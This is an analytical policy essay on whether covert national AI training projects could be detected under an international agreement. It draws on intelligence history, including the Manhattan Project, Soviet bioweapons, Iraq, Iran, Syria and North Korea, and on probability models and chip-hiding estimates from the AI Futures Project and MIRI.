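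American services face a harder task in China. According to press reports from 2017, Chinese counterintelligence broke up much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012 and killed or imprisoned more than a dozen of its sources. Replacing them would take years, and few of the lost sources would have known anything about AI.

Even so, China's commercial AI industry is fairly open. Its companies publish papers and release models for anyone to download and test, so American analysts can measure many of their results without spies. These companies also rent data center space abroad. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, note that more than 90 percent of public data centers lease space to several companies at once. An American firm's servers may be inches from a Chinese tenant's, and short-term local contractors often service them. Shah and Feldman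 worry about Chinese spying, though they cite no proven theft. The same arrangement would also help an American agent in Malaysia examine a Chinese company's servers.

A secret Chinese project would lack most of this openness, since it would not need to publish its models or rent space in a shared data center. The United States could therefore know a lot about China's AI industry and still miss the project it most wanted to find. China would find an American project easier to detect if a commercial company ran it than if it were classified, because a classified project would have trained guards and vetted staff. Even so, Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which had both.

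### Whistleblowers

A single insider, such as an engineer, might give the location of a site, explain what is being trained there, and hand over documents that a satellite analyst can check. The insider's account may be mistaken or exaggerated, but it shows investigators where to look. Defectors from the Soviet germ weapons program helped investigators in this way.

American AI employees have shown they are willing to speak up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. A company would struggle to hide a large forbidden run from such employees, or to rely on all of them to stay quiet. California law protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, and IFP supports a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would strengthen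 such protections.

These measures protect people who report to American authorities, so they would not directly help another country. An employee who told Beijing about a classified American project could go to prison for espionage, and China would learn of the project only if the press reported it or an employee took that risk. An agreement could help by requiring each party to make it legal to report violations to an international body, and perhaps to let the informant's family emigrate. Governments might agree to such a clause and still punish people who used it.

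The chance of a tip depends heavily on how many people know and how frightened they are. Suppose that 1,000 people know about a project, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a foreign government in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them tells is then

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If fear reduces each person's chance to 1 in 100,000, the result falls to about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a program that works well against companies may fail against a state. Rahman's low rating of whistleblowers against state evaders reflects the same problem.

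A strict government can make insiders less likely to report a secret AI project. It can choose loyal staff, prevent them from traveling and watch their families. It can also divide the work so that a technician who replaces faulty chips never learns what they compute and may not realize there is anything to report. Where the press and courts are not independent, even someone who does realize it has no safe place to go except a foreign embassy.

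### Better security could leave rivals guessing

Two of IFP's recommendations conflict. IFP wants American agencies to learn more about Chinese laboratories so that they can check whether China is keeping its commitments. It also wants American companies to restrict internal information, increase physical surveillance and run operations that "track and mislead" foreign spies. Each recommendation makes sense separately, but if China took the same security measures, American agencies would find it much harder to learn about Chinese laboratories. Chinese agencies already have reason to worry that the American measures would make American laboratories harder to monitor.

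Secrecy that protects a permitted AI project also makes it look more like a forbidden one. If the United States and China agreed to limit training and the United States complied, a Chinese source inside an American company might reassure Beijing by reporting that no forbidden run was under way. But Beijing couldn't rely on that report if American counterintelligence was known to plant false documents. A document planted to waste a thief's time might even describe a project that doesn't exist and cause a false alarm.

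Few people would leave American laboratories poorly guarded for this reason. A security gap that lets a foreign intelligence service confirm that a laboratory is keeping to a limit may also let it steal the model, and criminals can use the same gap. A stolen model would be worse for the United States than an anxious rival. China might reasonably reach the same conclusion about its own laboratories.

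Some of the conflict is avoidable, because a rival seeking reassurance needs different information than a thief does. The rival needs to know roughly how much compute a site has and whether a run exceeds the limit, but not the weights or the research code. A company could protect the weights and code while its government disclosed what the rival needs. But in practice, the same security measures often protect both kinds of information. A ban on phones, for example, stops employees from photographing both source code and the racks a rival would want to count. As companies tighten their security, governments that want to be believed will have to deliberately disclose what used to leak by accident.

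### How AI could change spying

AI has already made hacking easier. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, as Chowdhary notes. Cathedral's agents show that a small team now needs only hours to search a company's outside software for a way in. IFP estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. Language models can also translate and sort intercepted messages far faster than human analysts, which should help an intelligence service that collects more than it can read.

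Defenders can use the same tools. An AI system can review every login and file transfer in a company, and might have noticed Ding's copying long before Google did. It can also search for flaws in the company's software before an attacker finds them. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the July hearing that AI would change how services detect human spies as well as how they hack. It isn't clear which side will gain more. A state that isolates its network and uses AI to watch its staff could make it hard for hackers to get in and for recruited employees to get anything out.

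Automation could matter even more by reducing the number of people who know. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will do all of their companies' research by 2028, according to IFP. A secret project might then need a few dozen people, many of them guards and technicians, instead of hundreds of researchers. In the example above, cutting the number who know from 1,000 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of a tip from 63 percent to about 5 percent, even if each person is just as willing to talk.

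## How earlier secret weapons programs were found or missed

Governments have often hidden large technical projects from each other, and enough is now public about some of them to work out who noticed, how, and how long it took. These cases are the best available evidence on how quickly a project is detected when a state tries hard to hide it. They are weapons programs, mostly nuclear ones, so they may be a poor guide to AI.

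### Six programs and how long they stayed hidden

The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, almost as soon as it began. President Roosevelt approved a major effort in October 1941. That autumn a Soviet agent in London, probably the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on a secret British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible, and by March 1942 Soviet intelligence had drafted a summary for Stalin. The young physicist Georgy Flyorov also wrote to Stalin that British and American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which suggested the work had become secret. Spies at Los Alamos later supplied the bomb design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* traces their success partly to weak counterintelligence. Several agencies shared responsibility for security, the project couldn't be selective about scientists in wartime,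 and its leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies.

The Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden much longer. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, and within about two years it had set up a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, to expand its work on them. By the late 1980s the whole program employed perhaps 60,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Émigrés brought rumors of the outbreak to the West within months, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation believable. Western governments grasped the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

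Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can fuel a bomb. *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (Hansen, 2011) reports that American analysts believed a program existed, but neither they nor international inspectors had grasped its extent. In November 1990, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), American analysts judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed several parallel enrichment efforts, including one that used a type of electromagnetic machine the United States had given up after the Second World War. Iraq had probably been two or three years from a weapon.

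Iran began work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in about 1985. It later bought designs and parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology. American intelligence was watching construction at Natanz in 2001, and an Iranian opposition group publicly named the site in August 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached Natanz only after this announcement, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) credits the agency's monitoring system with uncovering Iran's enrichment. The inspectors then established a great deal about what Iran had done there. Iran started a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow in about 2006. American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching. Officials said they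 had followed it for some time, but they have not said how they found it.

American satellites had monitored the site of Syria's reactor at Al Kibar since 2001, but Syria had hidden the reactor inside an ordinary-looking building with no cooling tower or power lines. Israel identified it in 2007 from pictures taken inside the building, and bombed it that September. Hansen calls this a "good news story" of early detection, which seems generous, since the CIA's director thought the reactor was within weeks or months of completion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites the raid as a case of intelligence agencies identifying secret sites for the IAEA to investigate, but the IAEA heard about the reactor only after Israel had destroyed it, which its director complained about.

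North Korea probably began buying centrifuge technology from Khan in the late 1990s. American analysts had suspicions by 1999, and by late 2002 they had what they considered "irrefutable evidence", most likely from informants in Khan's network. They could not find a plant, and by 2007 officials described their confidence as only moderate. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in an existing building at Yongbyon, probably the most photographed nuclear site in the country. The hosts said they had begun the work in April 2009.

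| Program | Start | Size | First detection | Source of the tip | Detection lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | October 1941 | About 125,000 workers at its peak | Winter 1941–42 | Spies | Months |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | Perhaps 60,000 people | 1979 suspected; 1989 confirmed | Émigrés, then a defector | 6 years; 16 years |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | Several thousand people | 1991 (full extent) | Defectors and inspectors | 9 years |
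| Natanz (Iran) | Program 1985; site about 2000 | Built for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2001; public in 2002 | Satellites, then an opposition group | About 1 year for the site |
| Fordow (Iran) | About 2006 | Built for about 3,000 centrifuges | By 2009 | Undisclosed | 3 years at most |
| Al Kibar (Syria) | About 2001 | One small reactor | Seen in 2001; identified in 2007 | Satellites, then pictures from inside | 6 years |
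| North Korean enrichment | Late 1990s | About 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 | 1999–2002 | Probably informants in Khan's network | 2 to 5 years |

Several of these dates are approximate, and the lag depends on which event it is measured from. Natanz was found one year after excavation, but evidence of Iran's centrifuge program had taken about ten years to surface. The lag for the Yongbyon hall is 19 months only because North Korea revealed it.

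### What gave the programs away

People supplied the first solid lead in four of the seven cases in the table, if we count the émigrés who talked about Sverdlovsk. Satellite images supplied the first at Natanz and Al Kibar, but at Al Kibar the images alone had not persuaded American officials that the site was a reactor.

Satellites are also less useful against a government that knows what they can detect. In 1974 American analysts mistook drilling at India's Pokhran test site for a search for water or oil. In 1995 they recognized preparations for a nuclear test there, and President Clinton's government pressed India into calling it off. Before its next tests, in May 1998, India buried its cables, did as much as possible at night or between satellite passes, and returned every vehicle to its usual place by morning. The tests surprised Washington. The Americans had probably taught India what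 to hide by confronting it in 1995, and a government that acts on its discovery of a covert AI site could likewise teach the other side what to hide.

Size doesn't seem to predict secrecy well. The largest program in the table leaked first, and the second largest stayed secret longest. Wartime America had recruited scientists from many countries, some of them sympathetic to the Soviet Union, while Soviet biologists could rarely travel and had good reason to fear the police. Fear and isolation probably mattered more than headcount, as in the previous section's invented example of whistleblowers, but seven cases are too few to separate their effects from that of size.

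Suppliers were a weak point for the states that depended on them. Khan's network sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so informants inside it could expose several programs at once. A ring that smuggles AI chips would be vulnerable in the same way. Iraq's electromagnetic machines and the Soviet germ laboratories relied much less on a single foreign seller, and a state that makes its own chips would likewise be harder to expose through a supplier. Finding Khan's network didn't stop it immediately. The CIA recruited one of its key figures in early 2000, but the American and British services held back to learn more, and Khan kept supplying Libya until 2003.

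Outsiders found Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before any of them had made material for a bomb, but the Soviet Union had been producing germ weapons for years before Pasechnik defected. Early knowledge did not enable the Soviet Union to stop the American bomb, or the United States to stop North Korea's. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) finds that early nuclear inspections repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but that the weapons programs concerned were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. In Iraq's case, this was due more to Saddam Hussein's decision to invade Kuwait than to skilled detection.

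### Iraq in 2002 and the cost of a false alarm

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also believed it had mobile germ-weapon laboratories and probably up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found none of this. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq's enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991. The war that followed the invasion killed 4,486 American troops and untold thousands of Iraqis, according to Time.

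The failure to see Iraq's program before 1991 contributed directly to this mistake. Analysts had treated the lack of evidence as reassuring before the war. The commission calls what they learned afterward a "humbling discovery" that influenced their judgments for years. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but admitted they couldn't tell whether that period had already begun. Information became even scarcer after inspectors left in 1998. According to the Sun Journal, Laurence Silberman, the commission's co-chairman, said the agencies had worked from assumptions "based on what they had seen in 1991".

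Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable at first, but over time contrary evidence stopped weakening it. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed the rockets as a cover story because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things. Nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy said the tubes were not for centrifuges, but the majority overruled them. By early 2003, UN inspectors had made about 700 visits to some 500 sites, including about three dozen that American intelligence had suggested, and found nothing significant.

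A calculation with invented figures shows why those visits changed so few minds. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a program exists, and thinks inspectors would miss a real one 30 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 55 percent.

If the analyst thinks Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would miss a real program 95 percent of the time, the result is 79 percent, and the analyst has learned almost nothing from the visits.

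Other causes mattered too. The main source on the mobile laboratories, an informant code-named Curveball, had made up his story. The commission found no political pressure on the analysts' judgments, but Hansen thinks there was enough to discourage a thorough review of the evidence. According to an early Carnegie Endowment assessment (2004), the agencies' picture of Iraq's nuclear program seems to have been broadly accurate until 2002. The memory of 1991 therefore can't by itself explain why the error came when it did, though it left analysts poorly placed to resist when the question became urgent. Hansen still calls the nuclear analysis "essentially correct", which is hard to reconcile with what investigators found in Iraq. He had worked on proliferation estimates at the National Intelligence Council, which issues such intelligence estimates, and may be judging former colleagues kindly.

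Iraq had also made itself look guilty. In a review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA faulted analysts for not considering how events looked to a paranoid dictatorship. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of the decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy weapons, so even a well-placed Iraqi spy might have reported in good faith that the weapons existed.

### What the National Academies thought a state could hide

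In 2005 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, estimated how much nuclear material or production could escape notice. The committee's *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* treats stocks and production separately because hiding existing stocks is much easier than secretly making more. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads and would need few visitors, and its radiation would be undetectable beyond about 100 meters.

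Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on accounting, which is never exact. The US government's own plutonium records differ from its measured stocks by 2.8 tons, or enough for about 350 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each, because of errors in measurement and bookkeeping. A cheat can't safely hide an amount as large as the error, however. If the inspectors' estimate has a 95 percent margin of error *e*, and the state hides an amount *h*, the chance that its declaration still looks acceptable is

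Φ(1.96 × (1 − *h* ÷ *e*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The committee's example is a stock of 100 tons with a margin of 2 tons. The table applies the same formula to the earlier example of 10 million AI chips with a margin of 100,000.

| Plutonium hidden | Chips hidden | Chance that accounting misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 tons | 20,000 | 94% |
| 1 ton | 50,000 | 84% |
| 2 tons | 100,000 | 50% |
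| 4 tons | 200,000 | 2.5% |

A state that wanted to be confident of avoiding detection could thus hide only about a fifth of the margin, or 20,000 chips in this example. If those chips were H100s, they could still perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Even an honest state would fail the test 2.5 percent of the time. The formula assumes that the inspectors' errors are random, but real records may be biased in ways the inspectors can't measure.

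The committee concluded that Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons from such accounting. Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, Israel and India enough for one or two. The amount grows with the size of the legitimate stock. This is a problem for AI agreements because the United States and China have the most chips and the most reason to worry about each other. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if an agreement tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search only for those hidden before it began. They put the number of chips whose owners nobody could trace at roughly a million, which is closer to a rough ceiling on hidden chips than an estimate of them.

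The committee was much more confident about production. It judged that a secret weapons program "very likely would not escape early detection", and noted that American intelligence had learned of every known foreign program well before its first bomb. But sources disagree about what counts as early. The committee counts the detection of Israel's reactor at Dimona as a success because American aircraft photographed it under construction in the late 1950s. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* calls the same case an intelligence breakdown because the Eisenhower administration did not work out what Israel was building until late 1960. That was more than five years after Israel decided to start and at least two years after the digging began.

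The committee thought it practically impossible to hide plutonium production, but two years later Al Kibar came close to disproving that. The Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Could Still Achieve Nuclear ‘Breakout’ in Two Months* reports that a Pentagon study from January 2014 found that methods for detecting undeclared facilities and covert operations are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". The study's finding conflicts with the committee's judgment less than it seems to, because the committee assumed that states would cooperate by declaring their facilities and letting inspectors visit suspicious ones.

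### How well the comparison fits AI

Data centers use much more power than enrichment halls. The National Academies committee estimated that a centrifuge plant making ten bombs' worth of uranium a year would need about 10,000 square meters and 300 kilowatts, enough power for only about 230 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs more than 400 times as much power. It gives off 130 megawatts of heat, which is closer to the output of a reactor making ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year, about 250 megawatts.

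Infrared detection helps less than it might, because a data center gives off significant heat only once its computers are running. The Syrian reactor at Al Kibar was not yet operating when Israel bombed it, so it had no heat to detect. If a training run takes 100 days, a satellite that detects the heat in the second month leaves little time to respond. To find the site before the computers start, analysts have to recognize what the building is for, which they failed to do for six years in Syria.

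They would also face many more innocent explanations than they would for a hidden reactor, because hundreds of large data centers are in ordinary commercial use. The committee warned that a weapons program inside a big civilian nuclear industry would be harder to detect, and AI projects normally sit inside a big civilian industry. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, distinguish states that hide a weapons program from those that "hedge", meaning they build up lawful civilian capability and put off the decision to use it for weapons. A government with a large commercial AI industry could hedge without any secret building to find.

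Nuclear work also leaves physical traces that computing does not. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in Iran and found particles of highly enriched uranium, and similar samples from North Korea contained plutonium. An IAEA study estimated that 26 air-sampling stations could probably detect a plant extracting plutonium anywhere in the parts of the Middle East where one would most likely be. The stations would be poor at detecting centrifuge plants, which release at most about a gram of enriched uranium a year. A training run leaves only data, which its owner can move or delete before inspectors arrive. This is also a problem for honest owners, because inspectors can't take a physical sample that shows a data center never ran a forbidden job.

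The largest difference between these weapons programs and a covert AI project may be how long they take. Iraq worked on enrichment for nine years without finishing a bomb, so even a slow intelligence service had a chance to find the program in time. The Chinese data centers described earlier took roughly 12 to 20 months to build, and a 100-day training run would bring the total to 15 to 23 months. Of the sites in the table, only Natanz clearly has a detection lag shorter than that, though Fordow may too. Observers now have far more satellites than in 2001, which should help. A covert AI project might also need several generations of models to gain a lasting advantage, in which case even a three-year lag could be tolerable.

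Uranium enrichment and AI development both get easier to hide as the technology improves, but AI improves faster. Iran's IR-2m centrifuge does three to five times the work of the older IR-1, according to The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*, so a secret plant could shrink by the same factor. By one estimate mentioned earlier, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold every year. A head start also makes a program easier to hide. According to Iran Watch, one bomb requires 427 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 5 percent but only 33 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, because most of the enrichment work is already done. A state that begins with a finished or stolen model would likewise have less left to do in secret.

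### The programs nobody found

The table gives lags only for programs that were eventually discovered, so it makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. South Africa's bomb program came close to ending without being discovered. It employed about 1,000 people over the years, and never more than 300 at once. A Soviet satellite found its test site in 1977, and the Americans had strong suspicions, but Hansen says the existence of the arsenal still surprised them. The world learned that South Africa had built six bombs because President de Klerk announced it in March 1993, after his government had dismantled them.

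A large nuclear arsenal is unlikely to have stayed completely unknown, because bombs need factories, trained crews and usually tests. Secret germ weapons are harder to rule out, because a state can make them in ordinary laboratories and destroy them without leaving much evidence. A covert AI project could be even harder to reconstruct afterwards, since the owner could sell the chips and rent out the building.

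The table also leaves out successes. The National Academies committee lists Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries whose nuclear plans the United States learned about early, sometimes in time for quiet diplomacy, and agencies have presumably kept other discoveries secret. Most false alarms probably get little attention. One known case came in 1999, when an American team visited a North Korean tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri that analysts had taken for a secret nuclear site, and found it empty. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing the total number of programs, including those nobody found.

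## Models of how likely a covert AI project is to be caught

There is no historical detection rate for covert AI projects, so any estimate of the chance of catching one depends on assumptions about how often each kind of source would detect signs of the project, how many chips it would have, and how long it would need. The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project and MIRI, which both advocate an international agreement and acknowledge that their estimates are partly guesses.

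### A simple model of detection

Suppose that in any given year insiders have a 30 percent chance of exposing a project, while satellites and intercepted messages have a 20 percent chance each. (These figures are invented.) The project stays hidden only if all three sources miss it. If they succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance of that is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 45 percent,

so the chance of detection within a year is 55 percent. To stay hidden for two years, the project has to escape twice, and the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.45² ≈ 80 percent.

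Assuming that satellites, tips and intercepts work independently is optimistic, because a government could weaken all three at once by putting its chips inside a working smelter and staffing the site with soldiers who live there. In the worst case, satellites and intercepts would catch only projects that insiders were going to expose anyway, and the yearly chance of detection would fall to 30 percent.

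The results of successive years aren't independent either, because a project that survives its first year was probably well hidden. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with a 90 percent chance of detection each year, and half are careful, with a 20 percent chance. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 55 percent, but about 89 percent of the projects that survive it are careful. The table gives the chance that others detect a project before it finishes.

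| Time the project needs | Independent sources | Sources fail together | Half careless, half careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 33% | 16% | 39% |
| 1 year | 55% | 30% | 55% |
| 2 years | 80% | 51% | 68% |
| 5 years | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 10 years | Over 99% | 97% | 95% |

The breakout time matters more here than the choice of assumption. A project that needs ten years will almost certainly be caught in all three cases, while one that needs six months will probably finish before it is caught. The yearly chance of detection may also fall over time. Under an agreement that tracked every new chip, a cheater would have to get its chips before tracking began, so some of the most noticeable work could be over before inspectors arrived.

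Nobody has published measured probabilities to put into such a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon various methods could be ready, and think spies, whistleblowers and interviews could be in use within a year. These estimates are useful for planning but don't cover how often a spy would succeed.

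### What a warning would be worth

A system that catches most covert projects will also flag some innocent sites. Suppose analysts suspect 1,000 sites, and 50 of them are covert projects. A warning sign, such as power use that the owner can't explain, appears at 80 percent of the covert projects and 10 percent of the innocent sites. That produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of the warnings are correct.

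Analysts could wait for a second, independent sign that is as reliable as the first. About 32 real projects and 10 innocent sites would show both signs, so analysts would be right 77 percent of the time when they flagged a site. But they would miss 18 of the 50 covert projects instead of 10, and waiting would add to the detection lag.

The result also depends on what share of the suspects are real. A single warning is right 7 percent of the time if 1 percent of them are real, and 89 percent of the time if half are.

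Opinions about that share differ widely. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States would largely comply with an AI agreement because its courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. It compares the evasion it expects from China to German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. One participant in the online debate about the AI Futures Project's plan instead expects that governments frightened enough to accept strict limits would not want a covert project. An analyst who agreed with NIPP might treat as near proof a warning that someone with the second view would probably dismiss.

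The warning may also be hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project's plan would deter cheating partly by letting the United States and China destroy each other's compute. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that radar stations can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning about dangerous AI would come from experts who are known for disagreeing. One of the plan's authors had already replied to an earlier part of the critique that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo. If that is true, a president would still have to decide how to respond to a warning that is right 30 percent of the time.

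No probability model can determine how much uncertainty to accept in verifying an agreement. In 1963, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy. The American and Soviet positions on inspections reflected political judgments about how much of that uncertainty to accept. The article argues that anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode.

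### How many chips a state could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. The two countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Legal projects continue, with a growing stock of chips in monitored data centers. *AI 2040* presents the agreement as a recommendation but the events that follow it as predictions.

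A supplement to the scenario estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence". The estimate assumes that both governments carry out their part competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the time of the agreement, ten times the total at the end of 2025, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The covert project in the scenario's storyline has about 500,000. Readers of the supplement also cite a median of 1.5 million, which one author says does not yet account for detection.

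*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the scenario, puts the share of chips tracked at 98.5 percent, which would leave 3 million untracked. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. That figure describes where the chips are, and a government could still leave some of those data centers off its list.

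Public records are much less complete than this. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace only 78 percent of the world's chips to a particular company. Declarations and inspections would have to close most of the gap.

The record on smuggling is also discouraging. Epoch AI added up the chips in public smuggling allegations and got about 1.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which matches the top of the range in *AI 2040*. The comparison is rough, because smugglers supplied many separate buyers and no agreement required anyone to track the chips. But it suggests that the scenario relies on far better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

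Critics have also asked whether a state could avoid tracking by pooling many ordinary consumer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of frontier models. This reply seems sound for now, but according to the plan's summary, the plan assumes that untrackable compute will become feasible in about ten years.

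From assumptions like these, the AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project in its scenario has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. In *Plan A*, a post about further work by one of the scenario's authors, Larsen (2026) says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The group infers that a covert project would not be worth attempting. One reader objected that China could gain even if its project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime. This is a good objection to the inference, though not to the 10 percent figure. If the reader is right, cheating is more likely than the group thinks, and a larger share of suspected sites would be actual covert sites.

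### How slowly a small project would work

The estimate of less than 10 percent depends heavily on how long a small project would need. Larsen's best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, AI progress goes about six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. In the model behind this figure, a project with *k* times less compute is slower by a factor of

*k* ^ ((*a* + *b*) ÷ (1 + *b*)),

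where *a* measures how strongly research output depends on compute for experiments, and *b* measures how quickly further improvements in software become harder to find. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8, for example, the exponent is 0.78 and ten times less compute makes progress six times slower. The slowdown is smaller than the cut in compute because research output falls less than in proportion to the chips available for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated that relationship by polling AI researchers.

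In the scenario, about half of the 200 million chips go to AI research. If five companies (an invented number) shared those 100 million chips equally, each would have 20 million, 40 times as many as a covert project with 500,000. By the formula, work that would take one of the companies a year at full speed would then take the covert project about 18 years, or 7 to 28 years at the two ends of Larsen's range. This is roughly consistent with one reader's calculation that the scenario's covert project would succeed in about 2044, some 14 years after the limits take effect.

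The same reader asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to do what a racing company could do in one, especially when the plan makes research public. An author replied that the project would have far fewer chips than the legal AI industry. The author added that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, so the plan restricts new algorithms and tries to get most legal AI progress from additional chips.

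Another model implies that a covert project would progress even more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Both task length and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. The paper concludes that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. Taken literally, this means that a project unable to add chips would eventually stall. But the model rules out AI rapidly improving its own software without more chips, which is what a rival would have most reason to fear.

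Another reader argued that compute may not be the real limit. This reader assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the raw speed of an H100, so 1.5 million H100s could in principle match more than a million people. Estimates of the brain's computing speed vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write the software. But a large enough discovery in algorithms could make a hidden stock of this size sufficient, and the slowdown formula would then no longer be a useful guide.

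### When 100,000 hidden chips would matter

The danger from a hidden cluster depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In *AI 2040*, 100,000 hidden chips would be 0.05 percent of the world's stock. Legal projects would have better models and could use them to defend against whatever the hidden project produced. Under a long halt, no legal project would be ahead of the hidden one. In 100 days, the same 100,000 H100s could do 350 times as much computation as MIRI's draft treaty allows in one training run.

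One of the scenario's authors illustrates this with a halt that lasts until 2040 because governments can't agree on how to restart AI development. By then a covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research. That amount of progress is plausible even if research is slow. Suppose 10 percent of the hidden chips fail each year (an invented rate) and algorithms improve by 50 percent a year, the pace Rahman assumes under a treaty that restricts research. After ten years, only 35,000 of the 100,000 chips still work, but they can do what 2 million could have done at the start.

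MIRI is more optimistic about what a halt could achieve. In a defense of the draft treaty, one of its researchers guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but admits that nobody knows. That range includes chips that owners hide before the treaty begins. Since inspectors would track new chips, the hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out. Inspectors would also see the code for any monitored training run above 10²² operations, so a covert project couldn't use legal chips to test new methods at scale.

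MIRI would also have AI researchers monitored. One of its researchers guesses that without the 500 most important people in the field, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current pace. Auditors could keep track of 500 people, perhaps by working inside the companies that used to employ them. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would pay for whatever monitoring it needed, and might threaten to destroy the data centers of a country that refused.

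The argument makes a covert project look difficult, but the guess about chips is not very reassuring, because even 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than 100 times the treaty's limit for one training run. MIRI's case therefore depends on controlling research as well as chips, and research is harder to control. Its researcher cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Watching 500 people will also achieve much less once AI systems can do the research. The researcher gives this as a main reason to start a halt soon.

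The participant who doubted that frightened governments would cheat also puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project during a halt at more than 70 percent, and expects that other states would then bomb it. The figure is a personal guess, but in the simple model above, the chance of detection reaches 70 percent in less than four years even when the sources fail together. Other states would therefore probably find a slow project, but they might miss one that began close to its goal.

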